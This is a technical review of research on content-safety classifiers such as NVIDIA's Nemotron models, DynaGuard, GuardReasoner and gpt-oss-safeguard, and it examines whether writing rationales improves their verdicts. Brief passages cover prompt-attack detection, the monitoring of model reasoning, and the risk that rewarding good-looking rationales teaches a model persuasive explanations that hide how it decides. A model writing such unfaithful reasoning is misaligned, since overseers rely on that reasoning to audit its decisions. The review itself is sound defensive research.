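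A larger gap in the argument is that the researchers did not report label-only classifiers trained on the smaller datasets. The extra examples may have been just as redundant for a label-only classifier, in which case the saving would have little to do with rationales.

The classifier did better on custom policies when the researchers added CantTalkAboutThis, a collection of 1,080 dialogues in nine domains, each with instructions about which topics a chatbot may discuss. A banking assistant, for example, has to recognize when a customer strays from banking. With these dialogues and rationales for them from DeepSeek-R1, F1 rose from 0.871 to 0.893 on custom policies and from 0.862 to 0.909 on CoSA. These gains are relative to the classifier trained on 5,000 examples. The classifier trained on the full dataset scored 0.878 on custom policies, so the gain over it is 0.015 rather than 0.022.

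Training on the dialogues also compensated for short rationales. The classifier trained on the dialogues with one-sentence rationales scored 0.876 on custom policies, almost the same as the classifier trained with full rationales but no dialogues. Training on varied instructions may therefore provide much of the benefit of full rationales with less generated text. The study doesn't show whether this would work without any rationale, because it has no label-only classifier trained on the dialogues.

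Later work also suggests that training on varied policies is worthwhile. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* introduces a model for scoring chatbot answers, trained on extra data built around different safety specifications. The model reached an F1 of 0.946 on CoSA, although judging answers is a somewhat different task from judging prompts.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, did not help. Sreedhar and colleagues applied GRPO to a classifier already trained on 5,000 rationales, using examples close to its decision boundary and rewarding correct verdicts. In the best run, F1 rose by 1% on one set of responses but fell by 1% to 2% on all the other standard tests and by 1.1% on average. The models trained this way tended to miss more violations.

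### A smaller model and NVIDIA's later classifiers

Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google. They write that the same trends persist and that rationales help particularly with custom policies, but their scores don't support the second claim. Rationales raised F1 from 0.807 to 0.830 on standard safety and only from 0.831 to 0.834 on custom policies. The CoSA score rose by 0.019, but the DynaGuardrail score fell by 0.014.

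The DynaGuardrail average hides large changes in both directions. On prompt injection, F1 rose from 0.826 to 0.916, and on tax advice it fell from 0.874 to 0.745. The loss on tax advice seems not to be specific to one training run, since a Gemma model trained in both modes scored 0.874 on the same policy when it gave only a verdict and 0.729 when it wrote a rationale first. Its rationales evidently caused some of its errors.

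NVIDIA later released two classifiers based on Gemma-3-4B that can answer with or without a rationale. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes the first, from November 2025. In line with the study's findings, NVIDIA trained it on one-sentence rationales and included the topic-following dialogues. Writing a rationale raised its F1 on custom policies from 0.857 to 0.868 and lowered it on standard safety from 0.848 to 0.842. These changes were in the same direction as in the earlier result, but smaller. The gain on CoSA was 0.016, or about three verdicts.

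With the second classifier, the gain from rationales almost disappears. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports a separate score for each policy. On CoSA, these scores average 0.824 without rationales and 0.828 with them. On DynaGuardrail, they average 0.878 without and 0.870 with. This model also handles images and twelve languages, so its training differed in many ways from that of its predecessors. But its two modes use the same weights, and comparing them gives no reason to expect that writing a rationale improves verdicts on custom policies overall.

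An example in the model's documentation suggests that some of its rationales may contain little reasoning about the policy. A user asks about dietary supplements to lower cholesterol, and the policy allows general health questions. Only a few short sentences of the expected rationale are about whether the policy allows this question. A longer part is about whether the output should include a line about the chatbot's response when there is no response to judge.

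One result does recur. The game developer's policy benefited from rationales in every comparison for which NVIDIA published separate scores, although the film producer's did not:

| Classifier | Game, verdict only | Game, with rationale | Film, verdict only | Film, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained separately for each mode | 0.720 | 0.865 | 0.808 | 0.839 |
| Llama, trained in both modes | 0.765 | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.811 |
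| Gemma, trained separately for each mode | 0.722 | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| Gemma, trained in both modes | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.865 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Rationales could plausibly help with the game policy, because it permits much of what a standard taxonomy prohibits, but with exceptions. A classifier has to allow violence it was trained to flag, yet still flag a severed limb. However, all five rows use the same 40 prompts, so they are one small test repeated on related models. A stronger test would need many more policies of this type.

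## DynaGuard: training on thousands of different policies

The NVIDIA classifiers were trained on a single taxonomy and given custom policies only in tests. Hoover and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, instead trained DynaGuard on 40,000 policies, largely about ordinary business matters, and tested it on policies containing new rules. They also trained a version on labels alone, so their results are evidence on whether rationales still help when a classifier has been trained on many different policies.

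### How the researchers built DynaBench

The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand for DynaBench, DynaGuard's dataset. They used three language models to help expand these to 5,000, then read through the collection and removed rules that were ambiguous or badly worded. The rules cover user experience, regulatory compliance, content, transactions and task routing. One requires the chatbot to call the sales team if a customer has a budget over $90,000.

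Many of these rules require the chatbot to do something, so the classifier has to detect omissions. In one training example, the chatbot must warn anyone who mentions international travel that standard plans usually don't cover medical care abroad. A customer describes a backpacking trip through Europe and asks about insurance, and the chatbot recommends travel partners without giving the warning. This violates the rule, although nothing the chatbot wrote is wrong in itself.

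The researchers combined the rules into 40,000 policies. Half have three rules or fewer, and the longest has 86. A language model paraphrased the rules so that no wording occurred twice. For each policy, a model also wrote a dialogue between a fictional customer and a fictional company's chatbot. In some dialogues the customer tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled each dialogue one rule at a time. If $y_i$ is 1 when the chatbot breaks rule $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the label for a policy of $k$ rules is

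$$y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

Judging one rule is easier than judging a whole policy, so by checking rules one at a time, GPT-4o could produce labels for a task it would have found difficult in one pass. DynaGuard has to learn to judge the whole policy at once. But errors in the single-rule checks add up. If GPT-4o wrongly reported a violation in 2% of them, and these errors were independent, about 18% of compliant dialogues with ten-rule policies would get the wrong label. In one check of 50 training examples, two human annotators agreed with each other on 92%, but the human verdict matched the automatic label on only 76%, so the real error rate may be considerable.

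The researchers put more manual work into the 543 test examples. They chose eight kinds of business impact and fifteen sources of difficulty, such as counting, long policies and distractions. For each example, they paired one impact with one difficulty, wrote a policy and described by hand how the chatbot breaks or follows it. A language model then helped write the dialogue. In a sample of 25 test examples, the annotators always agreed, and their verdict matched the label on 96%.

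One test example shows why a rationale might be useful. A gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointment times to other users. A customer asks for morning appointments if a certain member trains on 14 August, and for afternoon appointments otherwise. The chatbot offers two afternoon appointments. The customer repeats the question for 15 August, and the chatbot offers 9 and 10 a.m. The chatbot never states when the member trains, but the customer can infer that she trains on the 15th, and the classifier has to make the same inference to find the violation.

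None of the test rules appears in the training collection, but many resemble rules that do. For example, the gym's policy also bans sharing internal company policies, a rule the researchers used as an example in their labelling instructions to GPT-4o. DynaBench therefore mostly tests models on new rules about familiar subjects. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, suspect that DynaGuard has also adapted to the benchmark's style, and test this by removing and reordering rules.

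### The two losses and GRPO

DynaGuard trained on two kinds of examples. About two thirds contained only a label, and the loss for each of these was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid p, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The remaining third also contained a rationale, which came before the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid p, x) - \log P_\theta(y \mid p, x, r)$$

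The first loss trains the model only to give the right verdict. The second also trains it to reproduce the rationale, and each token of the rationale adds a term to the loss. When the rationale has 150 tokens and the verdict has one or two, most of the terms concern the rationale's wording. A marker at the start of the answer sets the finished classifier's mode.

The released models started from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 from four safety datasets, which they had rewritten as policies. They then trained it with GRPO on 11,000 examples, sampling eight answers for each. Every answer contained a rationale and a verdict, so at this stage the model learned from its own rationales instead of a teacher's. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from an earlier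 version of itself.

The researchers stopped at 11,000 examples because overall validation results had levelled off. When they continued to 15,000, performance kept improving on DynaBench policies but declined on safety data.

### What the ablation shows

To measure how much rationales contribute, Hoover and colleagues trained two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DynaBench data alone. They trained the first on 40,000 labels and the second on 40,000 examples with labels and rationales, followed by GRPO. They trained a third version the same way as the second, but on safety data instead of DynaBench. The table shows F1 on the DynaBench test set and on WildGuard's test set, which covers general harm.

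| Training method | Training data | DynaBench | WildGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | DynaBench | 75.9 | 53.2 | 64.6 |
| Rationales and GRPO | DynaBench | 75.4 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Rationales and GRPO | Safety datasets | 33.3 | 79.7 | 56.5 |

Hoover and colleagues conclude from the averages that training for reasoning further improves performance, but the average rose only because of WildGuard. On DynaBench, where the rules were new but the kind of task was familiar, the version with rationales and GRPO scored half a point lower than the version with neither.

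A difference of half a point means nothing on a test of this size. For an accuracy of 75% on 543 examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{543}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. Both versions judged the same examples, so part of this error cancels out in the comparison. Even so, if their verdicts differed on a tenth of the examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points. The test could therefore miss a true gain or loss of two points, though probably not one of five.

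The 14.8-point gain on WildGuard is too large to be chance. Neither version had trained on safety data, so WildGuard's texts were unfamiliar to both. Perhaps writing a rationale helped the classifier use what Qwen3 had already learned about harm, while training on business labels alone had narrowed what it treated as a violation. The gain may also come partly from a change in how readily the classifier flags a text, which can raise F1 even if the classifier is no better at distinguishing violations from acceptable text.

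Rationales may not have caused the difference in results between the two versions. Unlike the first version, the second was trained on rationales, went through GRPO and could write a rationale during the test. Testing a version trained on rationales but without GRPO would have helped to separate these effects. So would applying GRPO to a label-only classifier, since GRPO can also reward verdicts given without rationales. Sreedhar and colleagues gained nothing from GRPO in the NVIDIA study, which makes rationales the more likely cause here, but they used a different model and different data.

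Safety data also did more to correct the weakness on WildGuard. The version trained on it scored 79.7, compared with 68.0 for the version that had rationales and GRPO but only DynaBench data. However, mixing the two kinds of data may lower the DynaBench score. The released 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard, which trained on both, scored 74.5 on WildGuard and 68.2 on DynaBench in label-only mode. Its DynaBench score is 7.7 points lower than that of the ablation's label-only version, though the two also differ in other parts of their training.

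For custom policies, the choice of training data mattered far more than rationales. The model scored 33.3 on DynaBench when trained on safety data with rationales and GRPO, and 75.9 when trained on DynaBench data with only labels. Some of this advantage must come from the similarity between DynaBench's training and test examples, but rationales did not make up for training on a different kind of policy.

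### Why rationales might add nothing here

Rationales do help a model that has not been trained on such policies. Li and colleagues ran the same size of Qwen3 on the DynaBench test set without further training. Using its built-in reasoning instead of answering immediately raised its F1 from 23.0 to 53.3 and its accuracy from 56.9% to 67.4%. If Li and colleagues used all 543 examples, these figures imply that it found 35 violations without reasoning and 101 with it. DynaGuard-4B, which answered without a rationale, found 178. It took 0.26 seconds per example, compared with 7.3 seconds for Qwen3 with reasoning.

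Hoover and colleagues found a similar pattern. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without DynaGuard's training, scored 60.7 when prompted to reason. The smallest DynaGuard, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 63.5 without writing a rationale.

One possible explanation is that training on many policies serves the same purpose as written reasoning. A model without this training has to infer what the task involves, for example that breaking one rule in a long list is enough for a violation, and writing gives it room to do so. After 40,000 examples, the classifier has learned the procedure and can apply it in a single pass. The NVIDIA study weakly supports this explanation, because adding dialogues with varied instructions made up for most of the loss from shorter rationales.

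The source of the labels may also matter. GPT-4o was instructed to discuss each rule and quote the relevant passages before giving its label, so a classifier trained only on the labels still learns from the results of written reasoning. Rationales might have helped more if people or a fixed formula had produced the labels.

Flawed rationales may also have hidden a benefit of training on rationales, since the second version also learned from those that GPT-4o wrote for its wrong labels. Comparing the two training methods on a smaller set of checked examples would test this.

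### The finished classifier in both modes

The released 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard can answer with or without a rationale, using the same weights. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues later ran both modes on two more tests in *ADAGUARD* (2026), while developing a classifier that writes rationales only for difficult cases. Kazemi Rad also helped develop DynaGuard. All scores in the table are F1.

| Test | Label-only mode | Rationale mode |
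|---|---|---|
| **Custom policies** | | |
| DynaBench | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues' unseen policies | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| **General harm** | | |
| Aegis 2.0 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| BeaverTails | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| HarmBench | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.4 | 67.3 |
| WildGuard | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| XSTest | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 86.5 | 86.2 |

The two modes perform about equally well on both sets of custom policies. The 0.6-point difference on DynaBench is about three verdicts out of 543, well within sampling error.

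Rationales raised F1 by an average of 1.4 points on the six general safety tests that Hoover and colleagues ran. The pattern was reversed in NVIDIA's model trained in both modes, where rationales helped only with custom policies, and only slightly. Neither effect is large, so the safest conclusion is that the type of policy alone doesn't predict when a rationale will help.

The second set of custom policies is closer to general harm than DynaBench. Kazemi Rad and colleagues took the content categories of public safety datasets, reserved 20 for testing and had a language model write policies for them. Llama Guard 3 scored 73.7 on these policies, compared with 13.1 on DynaBench, so the result extends the finding to new descriptions of fairly familiar harms. In this test, DynaGuard took an average of 2.34 seconds per text without a rationale and 6.73 seconds with one.

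Rationales could still help with certain kinds of rules even if the average scores are equal. DynaGuard-8B was wrong on 73.4% of the DynaBench examples that depend on factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with rules of several clauses and 53.4% of those that involve counting. It made no errors on examples with long contexts. Writing out the steps should help with counting and with rules of several clauses, but it can't supply a missing fact. If the fifteen types of difficulty are equally common, each has about 36 examples. Correcting seven counting examples, a fifth of that type, would then raise overall accuracy by only 1.3 points. Separate scores for the two modes on each type would therefore be more informative than the overall F1.

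### GuardReasoner, where rationales lowered the score

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a classifier to write rationales but did not train it on custom policies. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples from four safety datasets, along with the correct labels, and asked it to write step-by-step reasoning for each. The classifier learned to decide whether a request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it and whether the response is harmful. In a second stage, they sampled several answers to each example and trained the classifier to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, giving extra weight to examples it often got wrong.

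Liu and colleagues report a large benefit from rationales on these tasks. After the first stage, the 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 83.34, compared with 78.89 and 67.48 for two baselines without rationales. But the baselines differ widely, especially in detecting refusals (87.65 and 56.57), so the details of training evidently mattered a great deal. Rationales gave no advantage in Na's later comparison, so the label-only baselines here may have been weak.

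Liu and colleagues also argue that reasoning lets the classifier go beyond fixed categories and recognize new kinds of harm. GuardReasoner did badly on DynaBench, which is a hard test of this claim. When Hoover and colleagues ran GuardReasoner-8B with DynaBench policies in its input, its F1 was 51.1 without rationales and 22.0 with them. On the six general safety tests in the same study, rationales raised its average from 77.0 to 82.5.

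GuardReasoner's label-only score of 51.1 is no evidence that it applied the policies correctly, because a classifier that flagged every example would have an F1 of between 49 and 66. That range follows from Li and colleagues' results, which imply that between 178 and 269 of the 543 test examples are violations. The minimum is 178 because DynaGuard-4B found that many. The maximum is 269 because the untrained Qwen3 found 35 and made 234 errors in total, so it can't have missed more than 234. Rationales may have mainly changed how often GuardReasoner flagged a text.

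A plausible reason for the drop is that GuardReasoner's rationales return to the question it was trained on, whether a text is harmful. If a chatbot offers a forbidden discount, the model might write that the customer's request is legitimate and the answer polite, and conclude that there is no violation. When it gives a verdict immediately, such reasoning has less opportunity to affect the result. The smaller GuardReasoner-3B's result in Li and colleagues' test is consistent with this explanation. It found only 51 violations, less than a third of the total.

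The prompt may also have led GuardReasoner to give wrong or unusable answers. GuardReasoner was trained to answer "harmful" or "unharmful", but Hoover and colleagues' prompt called for "violation" or "non-violation". After a long rationale in its usual style, the classifier may have reverted to its original labels, which a scoring program might not recognize. The prompt also kept GuardReasoner's question about whether the chatbot's response is a "refusal" or "compliance", where "compliance" means doing what the user asked. A chatbot that grants a forbidden discount complies with the customer but violates the policy. If the classifier's rationale first concludes "compliance", the classifier could easily go on to answer "non-violation".

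These explanations are hypotheses. Reading a sample of the rationales would probably show which is right, and recall and false positive rates for each mode would show whether the classifier had only become more reluctant to flag. The result does show that a classifier whose rationales improve its verdicts on familiar harms can give much worse verdicts on unfamiliar policies when it writes rationales. DynaGuard shows no such drop, probably because its training included rationales about thousands of different rules.

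### Using explanations to correct another model

Hoover and colleagues also tried using DynaGuard's explanations to help a chatbot correct its mistakes. In label-only mode, DynaGuard adds an explanation when a marker follows its verdict, so a service can request explanations only for the answers DynaGuard flags.

The researchers tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as format or length requirements. Ministral-8B, a language model from Mistral, answered the prompts. DynaGuard-8B then received the instructions as a policy and judged each answer. When it found a violation, it explained the problem and Ministral tried again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. With GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 or NVIDIA's NemoGuard in place of DynaGuard, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

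In one run, DynaGuard caught most of Ministral's errors, but Ministral corrected few of them. Ministral's first answers broke the instructions on 232 prompts. DynaGuard flagged 157 of these, along with 43 of the 309 correct answers. After reading DynaGuard's explanations, Ministral corrected 32 of its failures, about one in five of those flagged. It did best with bulleted lists and corrected none of the errors in JSON, a structured data format.

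The experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. A second attempt can succeed by chance, and most of the answers DynaGuard flagged for a second attempt were wrong. The other classifiers are not a suitable control, because they may have flagged few answers or the wrong ones. In a better control, Ministral would retry the same 200 flagged answers after being told only that each had broken an instruction.

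## OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the effect of longer reasoning

DynaGuard can give a verdict with or without a rationale, but gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, always reasons first. Developers can choose only how much it reasons, so tests of this model can only compare longer rationales with shorter ones. Many general-purpose models offer a similar choice through a "thinking mode", in which they reason at length before answering. In several tests, more reasoning lowered accuracy, but it is still unclear why.

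### From policy to verdict

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. OpenAI made them by training gpt-oss, its general-purpose open-weight models, to label text under whatever policy the input contains.

OpenAI first developed this approach for Safety Reasoner, a classifier it uses internally. OpenAI gave the model policies and texts to label, and rewarded it when its label matched a human expert's. As with GRPO, the model learned from its own reasoning rather than copying a teacher's. OpenAI has published little about the policies and texts it used to train the released models.

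Given the shop's policy and the kettle dialogue, gpt-oss-safeguard generates two passages. In the reasoning channel, it might go through the three rules and count the 79 days. In the output channel, it gives only the answer in the format the policy specifies, such as "1" for a violation. A moderation program normally reads only the output channel. If the model reaches a length limit while it is still reasoning, the output channel stays empty and the program gets no verdict. In its user guide, OpenAI therefore advises developers not to cap the output, and to set the reasoning effort to low if they want shorter reasoning. The other settings are medium (the default) and high.

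Developers can also request a short rationale in the output channel. According to the guide, the model reasons more carefully when it has to provide one, but the guide cites no test of this. In its recommended format, the rationale comes after the verdict and so can't change it. Requesting a rationale could improve the verdict only by changing what the model writes earlier, in the reasoning channel.

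The guide suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the models can handle about 10,000. It also warns that adding more policies to the same input slightly reduces accuracy.

### Accuracy on several policies at once

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for an internal test in which each input contains several policies. An answer counts as correct only if the model judges the text correctly under every policy.

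| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |

The scores are low partly because errors add up. If a model judges each of $m$ policies correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it judges all of them correctly is $a^m$. For ten policies and an accuracy of 93% on each, that gives

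$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$$

or 48%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies its test used. If there were ten, the scores of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-120b would correspond to about 92.6% and 89.4% on each policy. The gap of 14 points in the table would then come from a difference of about 3 points per policy. Real errors are not independent, because a text that is hard to judge under one policy is often hard under related ones, so this is only a rough conversion.

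Both gpt-oss-safeguard and gpt-oss-120b reason before they answer, so the gap between them reflects the safeguard model's additional training on policy labelling, not the benefit of rationales. Measuring the effect of the rationale would require a label-only version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI did not test. Part of the gap may also come from OpenAI's labelling conventions, because the safeguard models were trained to match them and the experts who labelled the test may have followed the same ones.

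On public datasets, the policy training made less difference. Both safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, compared with 80.4 for gpt-oss-120b and 78.7 for gpt-oss-20b. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, the gains were 2.6 points for the larger model and 4.0 for the smaller one.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues found an even smaller difference on the custom policies they wrote to test their own classifier, AdaGuard. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.6 at medium effort and gpt-oss-20b scored 85.9. On WildGuard's general-harm test, the safeguard model led 86.0 to 76.9. In this study, the extra training helped much more with general harm than with custom policies.

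### Cost and the use of smaller classifiers

OpenAI names two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on enough good labels can be more accurate, and reasoning takes too much time and computing power to apply to all the content on a large platform.

A result from *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of moderation systems, is consistent with the first limit. Of the benchmark's 100 prompt-response pairs that contain hate speech, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 71.2%, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 flagged 64.4%. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter classifier trained to give labels without rationales, flagged 85%. But Qwen3Guard was in its strict setting, which also flags content it rates as controversial, and these rates don't measure false alarms.

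In some launches, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. To use less in areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant texts, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those.

The small classifiers need high recall because Safety Reasoner never receives the texts they miss. If they pass on 98% of violations and Safety Reasoner flags 90% of those, the system catches 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, of all violations. False alarms from the small classifiers matter less because Safety Reasoner can still clear those texts, though each one requires an additional Safety Reasoner run.

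In some cases OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so the user receives an answer without waiting for the review. OpenAI can intervene afterwards if the review finds a problem.

This arrangement makes ordinary benchmark averages less informative about the value of reasoning. Safety Reasoner receives only texts that a small classifier has already selected, so few of them should be obviously irrelevant. Rationales could help with the selected texts even if they make no difference on a mixed benchmark. A test would compare label-only and rationale modes on only the texts that the small classifiers pass on.

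### Rationales that misstate the policy

OpenAI's model card, *gpt oss safeguard 120b*, presents access to the model's reasoning as a way to find faults and increase trust in its decisions. In the technical report, however, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't match the policy in the input.

For example, the model might write that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, a common limit elsewhere, and correctly flag the kettle dialogue. The verdict is right because 79 days exceeds both 30 and 60, but the explanation is wrong. If only 45 days had passed, the same mistake would have caused a false alarm. A moderator who checked only the verdicts would not notice the mistake until such a case came up.

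OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on the content of the reasoning. Rewarding good-looking rationales could teach a model to write persuasive ones that no longer show how it reached its verdict. In a position paper that OpenAI cites, it and other laboratories ask developers to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone may keep it more informative, but also leaves errors about the policy uncorrected. In the report, OpenAI doesn't say how common these errors are.

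Asking the model to cite the rules it applied, as the user guide suggests, makes some errors easier to find. A program can check that each cited rule exists, but it would miss the error in the kettle example, because the model could correctly cite rule 2 and still get the rule's time limit wrong. A person would still need to compare the reasoning with the policy. OpenAI intends the full reasoning for developers and safety staff, not for general users, so the shop shouldn't simply forward it to a customer who asks why the chatbot withdrew an offer.

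### Low, medium and high effort

Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at all three effort levels. The table gives average tokens and seconds per text, F1 on their unseen policies, and average F1 on five general safety benchmarks.

| Effort | Tokens | Seconds | Unseen policies | General safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 8.1 | 86.7 | 91.2 |
| Medium | 570 | 22.1 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
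| High | 1,600 | 63.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 |

"Unseen" here means that the policies were absent from AdaGuard's training. OpenAI may well have trained gpt-oss-safeguard on policies about the same familiar harms.

Medium reasoning effort used almost three times as many tokens as low effort but did not improve the score. At high effort, F1 on the unseen policies fell by 8.9 points. The test set has 12,291 examples, so the standard error of each score is about 0.3 points, and the fall is too large to be due to chance.

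A length limit could have cut off the longest answers before the verdict. A parsing program could also have missed verdicts in an unexpected format. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't report a length limit for this model, or how many of its answers were incomplete or unusable, so we can't tell from their paper whether either happened.

Two other results make lost verdicts plausible. Scores fell on all five general benchmarks, even on HarmBench, where the model had a perfect F1 at low and medium effort. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so an F1 of 96 at high effort means the model failed to flag about 8% of them. Longer reasoning seems unlikely to have reversed so many easy verdicts, but a missing verdict can count as an error even on an easy case.

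The other result comes from OpenAI's tests of the same model on multiple-choice exam questions in 14 languages. Accuracy rose from 72.2% at low effort to 75.6% at medium and 76.8% at high, so high effort doesn't make this model's answers worse in general. It could still harm moderation, for example if the model finds more reasons to excuse a text as it reasons for longer. Counting the missing verdicts and scoring the remaining ones separately would distinguish between these explanations.

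### Thinking mode with fixed categories and changing rules

Two studies from March 2026 tested thinking mode in general-purpose models. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, compared two models with the mode on and off. Their benchmark has two tasks:

- **Fixed categories:** The model reads 1,400 texts and names every category that each one violates, out of twelve. Among the texts with violations, 81% violate more than one category.
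- **Changing rules:** The model judges 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for a news livestream, an esports chat, a shopping site and a programming forum. Anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. The esports chat, for example, forbids insults about gender but allows most others.

The main measure for the fixed categories is macro F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores. Drug abuse, with 34 texts, therefore counts as much as insults, with 575 texts.

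| Measure | DeepSeek-v3.1, thinking off | DeepSeek-v3.1, thinking on | GLM-4.5, thinking off | GLM-4.5, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed categories** | | | | |
| Macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Average share of violated categories found | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Share of safe texts cleared | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| **Changing rules** | | | | |
| Average F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
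| **Seconds per text** | 9.7 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 11.2 |

With fixed categories, both models did worse in thinking mode. They found fewer violations and cleared fewer safe texts, so they had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

The labels may exaggerate the loss for DeepSeek-v3.1. Three language models, including DeepSeek-v3.1 itself, voted on the labels, and human experts decided only the cases where all three disagreed. If DeepSeek-v3.1 voted with thinking off, the benchmark favours that mode, because some of its answers are scored against its own earlier votes. This can't explain the smaller loss for GLM-4.5, which didn't vote on the labels.

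On the task with changing rules, which is closer to what a policy-conditioned classifier does, thinking raised DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 by 0.05 and lowered GLM-4.5's by 0.02. Dong and colleagues call the benefit marginal and recommend turning thinking off for rule-based moderation. That is good advice for GLM-4.5, but DeepSeek-v3.1's gain is half the size of the macro F1 loss on which they base the recommendation. The gain is in some doubt, because the published table bolds the lower score, 0.60, although it otherwise bolds the better one.

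Adding examples gave much of the same improvement with far less computation. When Dong and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 on the changing rules rose from 0.604 to 0.638 with thinking off. The average gain across six models was 0.030. The examples did not help with the fixed categories.

Dong and colleagues also tried the two gpt-oss models but excluded them because so many of their answers were unusable, most often empty. With the fixed categories, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for 91.9% of the texts. With the changing rules, it failed on about 94% of texts under three rule sets but only 33% under the fourth. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' safety training, but the texts were the same under all four rule sets, so the wording of the prompt must also have mattered.

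gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is a further-trained version of gpt-oss-20b, so this result adds to the suspicion that missing verdicts contributed to the safeguard model's drop in performance at high reasoning effort. The result does not prove this, because gpt-oss-20b scored well in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' own tests and must have produced mostly usable answers there.

### Thinking on top of a written rationale

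In the other study from March 2026, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested how well general-purpose models detect prompt attacks, which are messages meant to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions. They instructed the models to act as classifiers and compared their F1 with thinking on and off, using 770 harmless messages to Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 attacks generated by a language model. They limited thinking to 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models and to low effort for the GPT models. Every model had a lower F1 with thinking on.

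Even with thinking off, each model had to write a structured rationale before its final verdict. It classified the user's intention, rated the possible harm, made a draft decision and then argued against that decision. The study therefore shows that more reasoning did not help models that were already writing a rationale, but it does not compare rationale mode with label-only mode.

The structured rationale itself may have helped. With every model tested, Le and colleagues' prompt produced a higher F1 than the prompt in OpenAI Guardrails, a software package that asks for a verdict directly. But the two prompts also differ in their instructions, so either the rationale or the better instructions could have raised the scores. For example, Le and colleagues' prompt tells the model to disregard fictional or academic framing and explains how to distinguish an attack from a legitimate question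 about security.

gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.804 on the same messages, slightly below the range of 0.814 to 0.871 for the general-purpose models with thinking off. Its precision was high, at 0.886, but it caught only 73.6% of the attacks.

### Overthinking is still a hypothesis

Dong and colleagues suggest that "overthinking" causes the lower scores, because long reasoning leads a model away from the literal rules. Le and colleagues suggest that internal reasoning adds unnecessary complexity when the instructions are already explicit. Neither study tests its explanation. Both measured final answers, and a model can give a wrong final answer without having first reached the right one.

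*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) provides a more precise definition. Let $A(t_{\le j})$ be the answer a model gives if it has to stop after step $j$ of its reasoning, and let $\tau$ be the first step at which this answer is correct. With $y^*$ as the correct answer and $N$ as the last step, harmful overthinking occurs when

$$A(t_{\le \tau}) = y^* \quad \text{and} \quad A(t_{\le N}) \ne y^*$$

If the answer is still correct at step $N$, the extra steps only waste time, which the paper calls verbose overthinking. The paper finds that reducing verbose overthinking does not reduce the harmful kind, so shorter rationales could save money without preventing these errors.

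Researchers could apply this test to the GMP texts by stopping DeepSeek-v3.1 at several points and recording which categories it lists at each one. Suppose a text insults someone's religion and nationality. If the model lists both categories early on and later drops one, that is harmful overthinking. If it lists only religion from the start, the problem is a narrow search, and stopping earlier wouldn't help. Either explanation could account for the large drop in the share of categories found.

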